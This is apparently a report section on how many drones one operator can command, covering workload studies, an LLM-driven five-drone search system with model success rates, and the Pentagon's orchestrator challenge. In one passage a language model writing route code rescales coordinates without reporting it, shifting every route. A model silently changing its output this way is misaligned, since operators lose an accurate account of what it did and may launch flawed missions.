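The researchers had estimated from earlier trials how much help each drone would need, which works out at about 40 seconds per drone in a seven-minute mission. Five drones would therefore take up 47 percent of the pilot's time, ten would take up 94 percent and 15 would need 141 percent. This calculation, the same as the fan-out formula, gave a limit of 10.6 drones. Xu and colleagues call this an upper bound because real links are slower and real mistakes have worse consequences.

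The pilots coped with 15 drones by doing less for each one. One said that with a small fleet he could change routes to finish the smaller buildings first, but with a large fleet his priority was to keep every drone safe. Two pilots suggested grouping the drones, for example by building, and giving orders to each group.

Grouping would help with only some of the work. Changing routes accounts for about 20 of the 40 seconds per drone. If group orders removed all of that time, the estimated limit would roughly double, to about 22 drones. Most of the remaining time goes to drones that have lost their position, and a group order would not fix that. The experiment also left out checking the photographs, since the drones only had to take them.

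### Watching a swarm whose size keeps changing

The size of a drone group changes during a mission as drones land to charge, fail or come back. Hunt and colleagues tested how this affects people who are only watching. In two online studies, a total of 34 participants watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through, and participants had to say which of four colours it had been. They then rated their workload from 1 to 7.

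When the number of drones changed by only two or four from one clip to the next, accuracy hardly changed. But people tended to report a higher workload after a small decrease than after no change, and an equal or lower workload after a small increase. Hunt and colleagues interpret the first result as effort left over from the larger swarm and the second as gradual adjustment. When the number changed by eight or more, the differences in workload faded. Accuracy fell after large increases and rose after large decreases.

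A simpler explanation for the small changes is that people gave ratings close to their previous ones. Someone who has just rated 12 drones as hard may rate 10 as almost as hard out of habit. This would produce both effects without any leftover effort, and it fits the lack of a clear change in accuracy.

The results for large increases are more useful to a designer, since they suggest bringing new drones into view a few at a time. The task was artificial, though, because software could usually report a missing drone. Hunt and colleagues say that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

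### One sentence for five drones

Language models can further reduce the effort of giving an order. In the 2026 system by Sautenkov and colleagues, one typed sentence starts a mission with up to five drones. A language model uses an old satellite map to pick places to inspect and shows them to the operator. Other software divides these places into routes so that the longest route is as short as possible. A small model on each drone then judges whether each picture shows the incident.

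The system's 244 successes in 255 simulated missions did not depend on one particular language model. With three drones each, three commercial models did about equally well:

| Model | Successful missions | Typical computing time |
|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.8-flash | 41 of 45 | 152 s |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 44 of 45 | 180 s |
| qwen3.8-max | 42 of 45 | 135 s |

These rates are probably higher than they would be in the field. The researchers pasted the fires, crashes and oil spills into satellite pictures, and they tuned the detector on the same maps they tested it on. The simulation also had no wind, obstacles or battery limits.

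Adding drones shortened the missions less than one might expect. The average flight time fell from 505 seconds with one drone to 363 seconds with five, and a simple formula fits the results:

flight time = 332 + 174 ÷ number of drones (in seconds)

Most of the 332 seconds is spent flying to the area and back, which every drone has to do. The second drone saves 87 seconds and the fifth saves only 9. Once computing time is included, the average mission took 657 seconds with one drone and 533 with five, and nearly all of the reduction came from the second drone. Even if commanding extra drones added no work for the operator, a commander might see little reason to send more than two or three to an area of this size.

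The operator's checking does not shrink in the same way. In the missions with burning houses, about a third of the pictures sent back did not show the fire. At 25 seconds each, the 37 pictures from a typical mission would take 15 minutes to check, which is longer than the mission. The real time would probably be shorter, because the same spot could appear in about ten pictures in a row. Each drone took a picture every 16 metres, and each picture covered about 170 metres. Sautenkov and colleagues suggest grouping pictures of the same spot into a single report.

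Here the drones shared a fixed area, so adding more drones should produce about the same number of pictures, but sooner. If a commander used the extra drones to search new ground, the number of pictures would grow with the fleet.

A short order also lets the software make more errors that go unnoticed. In an early version, the language model wrote code for the routes, and one model rescaled the coordinates without reporting it, which shifted every route. The researchers then used fixed software for this step. In the final version, bad routes still caused five of the 11 failures. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the detector did not report it, so checking the route before launch would not have helped. No human operators took part in the tests.

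### What a ratio leaves out

A claim such as "one operator, 100 vehicles" tells a commander little unless it comes with several other facts. The three studies differ widely on them:

| | Adams and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Sautenkov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per operator | About 100, some simulated | 15, simulated | Up to 5, simulated, with no operator in the tests |
| Who checked the images | Software, which read printed codes | Nobody | Software; an operator would have to check its reports |
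| How often people stepped in | Throughout, once with 14 orders in about a minute | About two lost positions per mission with 5 drones and six with 15, by design | Never |
| Link failures | Frequent | Lost positions only | Not simulated |
| Workload | Estimated, except for the eyes | Rated by the pilots | Not measured |
| Missed targets | No figures | No targets to find | 11 of 255 missions |

None of these studies measured how many targets a person finds while commanding a large group. The study with the most vehicles used targets that software could read easily, and the one that counted missed incidents had no operator. Their ratios therefore can't be combined into an estimate for a search mission.

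### The Pentagon's orchestrator challenge

The US military is now paying companies to develop group command. On 13 January 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) announced the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, together with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the Navy (DIU, 2026). The challenge offers up to $100 million in awards for software that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch-based orders into instructions for vehicles of different types.

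Frank Donovan, the general who leads the warfare group, said commanders should be able to state in plain language the effects they want, along with limits, timing and priorities, instead of clicking through menus or programming the vehicles. Companies had until 25 January to enter. They then compete in increasingly difficult trials and drop out if they fail one. Those that succeed can move on to further contracts.

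The Department of War (the Pentagon) announced on 19 November that it had advanced the programme, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL with a senior role in managing unmanned systems, said the department and industry were building capabilities that reduce operator workload. Newsroom America's report of the announcement gives no figures for workload, fleet size or errors. The department plans to publish the results when the challenge ends.

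For search missions, the most useful thing to measure would be how often operators notice that the software has misunderstood them. An order to "search the harbour but stay clear of the ferry" leaves the software to decide how far from the ferry to stay and whether the harbour includes the far side of the breakwater. If it leaves that area out, every vehicle may follow its instructions and the operator may still never see a picture of the target. The companies could test this by giving operators some plans with deliberate gaps and counting how many the operators correct before launch.
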